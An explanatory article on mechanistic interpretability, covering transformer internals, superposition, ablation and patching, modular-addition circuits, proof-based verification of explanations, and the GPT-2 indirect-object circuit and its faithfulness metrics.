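# How much can be learned by taking large neural networks apart

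## What it means to understand a neural network from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The biggest networks have trillions of them. Engineers write the procedure that sets these numbers, called training, but they do not choose the numbers themselves, so the result is a working system whose inner organisation nobody designed.

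Researchers can also study such a system purely from outside, by varying the input and recording the output. Such tests can confirm that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. This limitation is one of the main reasons for looking inside.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

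Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Given the input "The capital of France is", a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The list might hold a thousand numbers in a small model and more than ten thousand in a large one. This running list, one for each position in the text, is called the residual stream.

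The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and a layer changes a list only by adding to it. If h stands for the list at one position, a layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where the attention step also draws on the lists at earlier positions, and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") is the layer's block of neurons. Since every step is an addition, the list at the end equals the original list plus everything that the layers wrote to it along the way. Researchers can therefore ask how much each component contributed, and much of the work on transformers depends on this.

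Attention heads move information between positions. From the list at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are shorter lists. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at each position up to that point, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. At "is", a head might give "France" a share of 80 per cent, and the stream at "is" then contains something about France.

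Neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list and passes it through a simple function, such as ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of its own by that activation and adds it to the stream.

After the last layer, the model compares the list of numbers at the final position with a list for each token in its vocabulary and converts the match scores into probabilities. If training went well, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

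The weights in these sums are parameters of the model. A layer with 1,000 numbers per position and 4,000 neurons needs about 8 million weights for its neurons and about 4 million more for its attention heads, and a model has dozens of such layers. The weights start out random. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the model predicts the next word in a piece of text, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times.

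### Full access is not an explanation

Anyone who has the file can inspect all of this machinery. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, notes that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly and can record, silence or stimulate any neuron, yet do not understand why the network's operations lead to the behaviour they see.

Large neural networks are hard to understand partly because of their size. Reading the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model at one per second, without sleep, would take about 1,000 years, and a trillion-parameter model would take more than 30,000. A computer can read the smaller model's file in minutes, but reading faster does not help much. Someone who had memorised all 32 billion numbers could still find out how the model responds to a new prompt only by doing the whole calculation, just as the model does. The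 file also has no labels showing which weights relate to France or to capital cities.

So understanding a network means having true statements about it that are much shorter than a full description of the network, rather than having access to it.

### Where the claim comes from

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea that, with enough effort, people can find such statements for at least part of even the most complex network. Most earlier work had looked for simple explanations of a network's behaviour as a whole. The group, then at OpenAI, asked what would happen if researchers took single neurons, and even single weights, seriously enough to spend thousands of hours tracing them.

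Researchers studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and their best-supported example was a family of neurons that respond to curves. They collected seven kinds of evidence for this. For example, when they generated images to maximise a neuron's activation, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph, one curve detector's activation gradually fell as the detector for the next orientation became active. They could also work out a method for detecting curves from the weights, and when they set weights by hand to follow that method, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They still could not rule out that these neurons occasionally respond to something else, and they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

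The general claim is an extrapolation from cases like this. Olah and colleagues wrote that it "seems like, with sufficient effort," one could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about small groups of connected parts. They said they had only begun to understand a single vision model. They called their main theses speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, of which two survive in modern biology and the third turned out to be badly wrong.

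They also suspected that different networks develop similar parts, though they described their evidence as anecdotal. Whether they are right matters a good deal for what "enough effort" would mean, because if networks don't share parts, work on one model won't carry over to the next and researchers will have to start again each time.

Barez and colleagues use the term "ambitious interpretability" for a stronger hope, that of a complete account of the mechanism. An older, opposing view is that the network is a closed box and only its inputs and outputs are worth studying. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, came close to this view in October 2024, when he said that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what goes on inside neural networks, although some interesting clues were possible. The Spanish technology site Xataka quotes him in *El miedo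 a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*. Bengio is also a senior adviser to the survey by Barez and colleagues, which describes the present limits as open challenges and not fundamental barriers. Olah has had doubts too. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, quotes him as saying that "a large fraction of the neural network universe" may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

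Bengio's clues and Olah's partial understanding are not obviously different. Taken literally, the claim that researchers can partly understand any network is almost impossible to refute, because one well-explained curve detector would satisfy it. The disagreement is over how much of a network researchers can explain and what would count as an explanation.

### Features, circuits and superposition

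Olah and colleagues define a feature as a quantity that the network computes from its input, such as how strongly an image contains a curve at a certain angle. A feature usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The simplest case is a single neuron. Barez and colleagues also require that the feature's activation predicts when a concept is present, and that changing the activation changes the related behaviour. They add that a network may use concepts that people have no word for.

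A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights are positive for wheels at the bottom of its field of view and for windows at the top.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated, and this makes features harder to find than if each neuron stood for one concept. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons also make circuits harder to trace. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

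The most influential explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that Cammarata himself has disputed since October 2026, as Xataka reports. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap a little. Two neurons are enough to show how this works and what its drawback is. Suppose the network tracks whether a text is in French, contains a date, is verse, is computer code, or is about sport. Each of these five features gets a direction in the plane of the two neurons, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon, and the neurons can take negative values. Reading a feature back out means multiplying its two numbers by the two activations, adding the products, subtracting 0.31 to remove small disturbances, and setting any negative result to zero.

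| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Read-out for French prose | Read-out for French verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Date | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Verse | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Sport | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0 | 0 |

For French prose the activations are 1.00 and 0.00, which give a reading of 0.31 along the date direction even though the text contains no date. The subtraction removes this interference. For French verse, the directions for French and verse add up to activations of 0.19 and 0.59, which lie closest to the date direction. The read-out therefore detects neither French nor verse, and wrongly detects a date.

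Features at neighbouring corners, such as French and date, can both be recovered when they are active together. The five pairs that are not neighbours all fail in the same way. Whether that matters depends on how often such pairs occur. If each feature is active in one text out of a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about one text in a thousand, and storing five features in two neurons is worth the occasional error. If each is active in half of the texts, two or more coincide in 81 per cent of them and the scheme is useless.

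In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that training produces this arrangement by itself. When features were often active, a two-neuron network kept the two most important of five features and dropped the rest. When features were rare, it stored more than two, despite the interference between them. This showed that superposition occurs in some neural networks, though the researchers thought it very unclear how much of the result carries over to real ones.

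A space with thousands of dimensions can hold vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane can, and features along any two of these directions interfere very little with each other. Researchers exploit this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features.

However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three other ways they can arise. The simplest needs only two features and two neurons. If one feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other has the direction (0.71, −0.71), each neuron responds to both features because neither direction lines up with a single neuron. But the two directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere with each other.

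### Testing by interference: ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a model uses a component by changing that component and watching the output. Seeing that the component is active when a concept appears is not enough to show this.

Given the text "Marta Kowalski came in late. Marta", with each name a single token, a language model will often predict "Kowalski" next. Barez and colleagues describe the circuit that does this kind of copying in a very small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no neurons. A head in the first layer writes into each position a trace of the token before it, so the stream at "Kowalski" records that "Marta" came just before. In the second layer, an induction head at the repeated "Marta" computes a query that matches this trace. The head puts most of its attention weight on "Kowalski" and copies the surname forward.

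Ablation tests whether the induction head contributes to the prediction. The experimenter runs the same text again with the head's output replaced by zeros or by its average over many texts, and measures how far the probability of "Kowalski" falls. Such experiments have confirmed that induction heads contribute to the copying in small models without neurons.

Patching gives more specific information. The experimenter runs a second text, "Marta Lindgren came in late. Marta", saves the head's output at the last position, and inserts it into the run on the first text. If the model now leans towards "Lindgren", then the head's output carried the surname and not just some general signal to repeat a name. One can put a number on this. Let M be the model's score for "Lindgren" minus its score for "Kowalski", and say that M is −4 on the first text, +4 on the second, and +2 on the first text after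 the patch. The patch has recovered

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

of the difference between the two runs, and the remaining quarter must come from somewhere else.

Both tests can mislead. Some networks contain several groups of components that do the same job, and switching one part off can cause others to take over its function, which Quanta Magazine calls "emergent self-repair". A head can then look unimportant under ablation even though it normally performs most of the task. An ablation can also make a head look too important, by damaging the model so broadly that the surname is lost along with everything else. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking unrelated behaviours too, and comparing the result with that of removing random components of the same size.

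### Four measures of "partly"

There is no agreed unit for how much of a network someone has understood. Barez and colleagues complain that different methods report incompatible scores and that published results often come from hand-picked examples. Four measures cover most of what people mean when they say how much of a network they understand.

Coverage is the share of a network, or of its behaviour, that an explanation accounts for. It can be a share of the neurons, the variation in the activations, the inputs on which some behaviour occurs, or the model's predictive performance. To measure the share of predictive performance, researchers substitute the explanation for the part it describes and look at the loss, which is the penalty for poor predictions. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 6.0 with the part deleted, and 2.4 with the substitute in place. The substitute recovers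 3.6 of the 4.0 points, or 90 per cent. If the experimenter deletes the part in a more destructive way, for instance by filling it with noise, and the loss rises to 10.0, the same substitute scores 95 per cent, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader also knows how the part was deleted.

Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the network computes. Researchers usually test it by ablation and patching. A circuit is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when the experimenter overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from a different input. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

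The length of the explanation gets less attention. It is not one of the five dimensions that Barez and colleagues propose, and they cover it mainly through sparsity, the number of parts that an explanation uses. Yet length determines whether anybody can use the result, because a person can check a diagram with ten features but would need a further explanation to understand one with ten thousand.

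The last measure is whether the account predicts behaviour on new inputs. Barez and colleagues define this as how much better people who have seen the explanation can guess what the model will do than people who have not. If people guess correctly 50 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the explanation scores 30 points. Olah and colleagues suggested a stricter version for circuits, in which someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights.

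These measures trade off against each other. The complete list of parameters has perfect coverage and faithfulness, but it is as long as the model and no human can predict anything from it. The sentence "the model repeats surnames that appeared earlier in the text" is short and predicts quite well, but it can't be called faithful, because it would be just as true of a model that repeated surnames by an entirely different mechanism. The account of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 is faithful and reasonably brief, but it covers only a very small part of the network.

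An explanation can also predict the model's output correctly without being faithful to its mechanism in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the surname comes from a cruder mechanism that copies the most recent capitalised word other than "Marta". Every test text with a single surname will support the wrong explanation. To tell the two mechanisms apart, the experimenter has to think of testing a text with two people, such as "Marta Kowalski met Jonas Lindgren. Marta".

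High average accuracy can hide consistent errors on particular kinds of text. In the two-neuron example, the rule that a read-out above zero means the feature is present is correct for about 99 per cent of the texts in which any of the five features is active. Its errors all occur on particular combinations of features, such as French verse. The rule could look flawless on a test set without French verse, but it would be wrong every time for someone who cared only about French verse.

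## Modular addition, a small network explained almost completely

Inspection has gone furthest on networks so small that researchers can run every possible input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. Training used 30 per cent of them, and the network then answered nearly all the others correctly, so it can't simply have memorised the answers it was trained on.

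### Addition by rotation

The network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotating, much as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. First it turns each number a into two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is called the frequency, and it sets how far round the circle the point moves when a goes up by one. Then the network combines the coordinates of the two inputs using the school identities for the sum of two angles:

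cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally it gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Sums above 113 need no separate step, because a full turn brings the point back to where it started.

A clock face with 12 numbers is small enough to work through by hand. Take 10 + 5, which should give 3, at frequency 1, where neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart. The number 10 sits at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866. The number 5 sits at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The identities give

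cosine of the sum: 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0

sine of the sum: (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 belong to 90 degrees, which is where 3 sits.

But 2 and 4 score almost as high as 3. Adding a second frequency separates their scores. At frequency 5, adding 1 to a number moves the point by 150 degrees, so neighbouring numbers end up far apart.

| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
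|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer's lead over the next best grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers the problem is worse, and the network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

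The identities require the network to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention heads can do this, because a head multiplies the values it moves by shares that depend on the input. Two of the network's four heads produce such products, each for one frequency, while the other two mainly strengthen the signal. The neurons compute the remaining products. Nanda and colleagues showed this by fitting formulas to the neurons' activations. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from products at a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance.

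### How good the evidence is

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue in the weights. They split the lists of numbers that represent the 113 inputs into waves, and only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength. The later calculation uses five of these. The weights from the neurons to the output scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted waves explain 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activations along these directions.

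The output scores also fit this explanation. There are about 1.4 million of them, one for each combination of sum and candidate answer, and a formula with just five fitted numbers explains 95 per cent of their variance.

The ablations support the same account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

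The percentages need some care because the intact network's loss is only 0.00000024, so a large relative change can be tiny in absolute terms. Nanda and colleagues leave the direct path around the neurons out of their explanation because deleting it does not change the accuracy, yet deleting it nearly quadruples the loss. Anyone impressed by the 70 per cent improvement should be equally troubled by this increase. The rise in loss to 5.27 is much stronger evidence than either change.

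The explanation also helped clarify a training pattern known as grokking. The network fits its training examples early, but its accuracy on other sums stays low until about 10,000 passes through the data and then climbs quickly. Nanda and colleagues took snapshots of the network during training and measured each one's loss with only the five frequencies left in. This loss began to fall well before the loss on unseen sums did. The rotation circuit formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, and the memorised solution faded afterwards. Someone who tested only the network's answers during that period would have concluded that it had learned nothing general. However, the researchers knew which frequencies to look for because they had already analysed the finished network, and they could not predict when accuracy would jump.

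### A second algorithm for the same sum

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four used rotation, but with three or four frequencies instead of five, and mostly different ones. This suggested that different networks learn the same algorithm but vary in the details.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and showed that such networks do not always learn the rotation algorithm, which the paper calls the Clock. When they fixed the attention heads to give every position the same weight, the heads could no longer multiply the inputs, and the network learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

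The Pizza algorithm begins with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On the clock face, the midpoint for 10 + 5 has the coordinates (−0.18, −0.18), and the midpoint for 1 + 2 has (0.68, 0.68). Both lie on the same line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3, unless it falls on the centre itself. Each answer has its own line, and the lines cut the circle into slices. To find the right slice the network needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score for a candidate c is approximately

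|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The factor is 0.97 for 1 + 2 and 0.26 for 10 + 5. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every possible answer gets the same score. Networks compensate by using several circles. In the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined, one circle alone gave 32.8 per cent correct answers and three circles gave 91.4 per cent.

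The extra factor detectably changes the output, which is how Zhong and colleagues told the two algorithms apart. When they isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the output scores. The Clock formula explained about 75 per cent, although the network was not using the Clock. Someone who tested only the Clock formula might have taken this result for a decent partial explanation. It falls within the 60 to 80 per cent that Barez and colleagues describe as typical for circuits.

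Which algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how strongly attention could respond to the input and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger. Wider networks switched at a higher attention strength. Some networks may use a mixture of the two, and many use neither in a clean form. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks in these experiments arranged the numbers in circles, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these for later.

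However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for identifying a number from partial information about it. If so, whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on how abstractly one describes them, and a description that fits both is less informative about either.

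A full-size language model seems to add in yet another way. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, uses the same circuitry for ordinary sums and for questions like which month comes six months after August. It uses a single mechanism for addition in base 10, rather than the circle of 12 for months and circle of 7 for weekdays that one might have expected. The toy networks gave researchers a good idea of what to look for in the larger model, but not of how it works.

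### Two explanations of one network

Modular addition is a simple example of what mathematicians call a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members so that every combination can be undone. Another example is the set of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. Doing two reorderings in a row always gives the same result as a single reordering from the set, and a network can learn to predict which one.

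In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the rotation idea to such tasks. They proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with each candidate answer. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same architecture on the same task and found no evidence of this multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

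They proposed instead that neurons represent where individual objects end up. For example, one neuron might detect whether object 5 lands in first place. Each of the two reorderings contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's sum, and the contributions cancel exactly when the combined reordering puts object 5 first. Five objects and five places give 25 possible pairings, and knowing which of them occur identifies the result. The reorderings that put a given object in a given place form a coset.

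Stander and colleagues tested this by removing every neuron that did not fit the coset pattern, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should make the cancellation easier to read, and the loss fell. They concluded that they had "completely" reverse-engineered the network. But Chughtai and his co-authors had also backed their account with ablations, and Stander and colleagues conceded that most of the earlier evidence fit either explanation.

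Two groups had examined the same small network, with access to every weight and every possible input, and disagreed about its algorithm. More ablations of the same kind were unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test, which is to use the explanation to prove that the network is correct on at least a certain share of inputs. One can always prove this by running every input, but that takes a long time and requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. Explanations can then be judged by how short the proof is and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy.

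One way to construct such a proof is to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Suppose that on some input the idealised network scores the right answer at least 5 points above any other. If the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 3 points, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof can't count this input as correct, even though the real network may well get it right. This is stricter than ordinary ablation, because the proof must allow for the worst possible values in the unexplained parts of the network.

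Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 tiny transformers with one attention head and no neurons. Each network receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. They wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this explanation to different degrees. Four of these strategies show the pattern.

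| Proof strategy | Calculation steps | Numbers left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also use the head's preference for larger numbers | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Simplify the attention calculation further | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

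The third column measures the length of an explanation by counting the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour in full. The second proof works because, in this architecture, a network that is right on the simpler inputs must also be right on the others. This proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. In the later proofs, the guaranteed accuracy falls quickly because each further simplification departs a little from what the network does. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

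Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the dispute over reorderings in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks on the 120 reorderings and turned the coset explanation into a proof, but the proof could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 per cent for any network. The matrix explanation did not yield a useful guarantee either, because it does not explain the step that does the multiplying. Wu and colleagues concluded that both explanations describe real properties of single neurons but do not show how the neurons work together.

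Their own explanation combines the two and adds how the neurons fit together. For about half of the networks, it guarantees nearly 100 per cent accuracy, and computing this guarantee takes a third as long as running every input. It guarantees nothing for the other half. When they looked into the failures, they noticed for the first time that many of these networks depart from the explanation, for instance by lacking some of the neurons it requires.

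An explanation could still be correct despite a guarantee of 0 per cent, because the proof may have given too low a bound. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction as before. The interventions were therefore never good evidence for that explanation in particular.

Proofs have also filled a gap in the account of modular addition, which is how ReLU neurons produce the required waves. Wu and colleagues report that Yip and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons together approximate an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. This made it possible to bound the network's error with a calculation that grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

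The main obstacle to proving similar guarantees for larger networks is error with no known structure. If a hundred leftover terms of size 0.1 have random signs, they usually add up to about 1, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 10. When one calculation feeds into another, these worst cases multiply. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their tiny transformer. The matrix that determines attention is a product of several others, and one simple pattern describes that product almost perfectly. But when they simplified each component matrix separately and assumed that the errors would combine in the worst way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small in a working network. One option would be to give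 up certainty and accept arguments about what typically happens.

### Size, cost, coverage and remainder

The network that Nanda and colleagues explained has about 227,000 parameters, going by the dimensions they give. Training it took little computing power, only 40,000 passes through some 3,800 sums. The main difficulty was the analysis, which they write took "significant amounts of manual effort" and would need to be automated for larger models.

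The explanation accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores across all possible inputs, and 85 per cent of the neurons follow a simple formula. The unexplained remainder consists of 79 neurons with less regular activations, the path that bypasses the neurons, and small deviations from the ideal waves, none of which has much effect on accuracy.

The explanation fits some networks that do modular addition less well than others. In one variant that Nanda and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the sums, the same kind of formula explained only 64 per cent of the variance in the scores, although the network's answers were almost perfect.

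The conditions were also unusually good. Stander and colleagues point out that they could run the network on every input, that mathematicians had long understood the task, and that they knew from the mathematics which patterns to look for. They still found the work "quite challenging".

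## One behaviour in GPT-2 small and one in Chinchilla

Researchers ran the modular addition network on every possible input, which they can't do with a language model. The first people to take language models apart in the same way therefore picked one narrow behaviour and looked for the circuit behind it. In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

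They generated test sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, and measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of the sentences. This measure ignores every other word in the vocabulary. The average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at roughly 80 per cent. So the study explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but not how it predicts that the next word is a name.

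### How the circuit picks "Mary"

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of them take part in the behaviour and grouped these into seven classes. Together, these heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

| Class of head | Number | Works at | Attends to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
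| Previous token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | a trace of the name before "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | the same, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | which name and which position to avoid |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
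| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | little, unless the name movers are missing |

They found the classes by working backwards from the output, using a refinement of patching that they call path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model, whereas path patching changes it only for one chosen recipient and holds the other heads at their original values. They took the replacement activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but meant that no name appeared twice.

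Two kinds of head detect the repeated name at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". As in the "Marta Kowalski" example, induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", where previous token heads have recorded that the preceding word was "John". In that example the induction head then copied a word, but here its output works as a pointer to a position, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

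The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the name movers and lowers their attention to "John". It has two parts, the name itself and the position where the name first stood. To separate them, the researchers patched in activations from sentences in which one or both parts were different. The resulting score difference was roughly

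2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each term is 1 if the information is intact and −1 if it points to the other person. With the position reversed and the name intact, the formula gives −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". The position counts for more than twice as much as the name.

The name movers give 59 per cent of their attention to the right name on average and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The negative name movers do the opposite, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from heavy penalties when it is confidently wrong.

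### Backup heads and the completeness test

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads began to copy the name instead. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers, though only four of these behaved like ordinary name movers before the removal. They guess that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Such self-repair can make an important head look unimportant under ablation.

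Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To measure faithfulness, they replaced every head outside it with its average activation. The score difference dropped from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. The simpler circuit is therefore the better explanation by faithfulness alone, even though it leaves out half of the original circuit's heads.

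The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions. The experimenter removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and the two should still behave alike. If the name movers are removed, the 13-head circuit fails while the whole model keeps working because it has backups. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. It failed when they used a search that picked heads one by one to maximise the mismatch. The worst gap was 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score difference, and most of the sets that produced such gaps made no obvious sense. The researchers could not try every combination, since 26 heads alone allow 67 million.

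Minimality requires every head to matter in at least some situation. All 26 passed, but the test was lenient. For each head, the researchers only had to find some set of other heads whose removal made that head contribute at least 1 per cent of the original score difference.

None of these tests altered the neurons, which hold about two thirds of the weights in each layer. Removing the neurons from any single layer except the first did little harm, but removing them from all the later layers at once left the model unable to do the task. Their contribution is unknown. The 87 per cent was therefore measured on a circuit of attention heads running with all of the model's neurons in place.

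The explanation led to one successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it choose the wrong one more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, the wrong name scored higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4 per cent of the time. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

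### Scores that move with the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies of this kind and found that no two had removed the rest of the model in the same way. They then repeated the faithfulness test on the indirect-object circuit using different procedures.

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced single connections, which is closer to the original claim, the median score rose to well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the complete model does. The score fell when they used activations from one other sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word position instead of respecting the positions the circuit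 specifies.

The percentage also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's score difference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average to 138. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gives the lower figure on the real data. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, a few of which scored tens of thousands of per cent.

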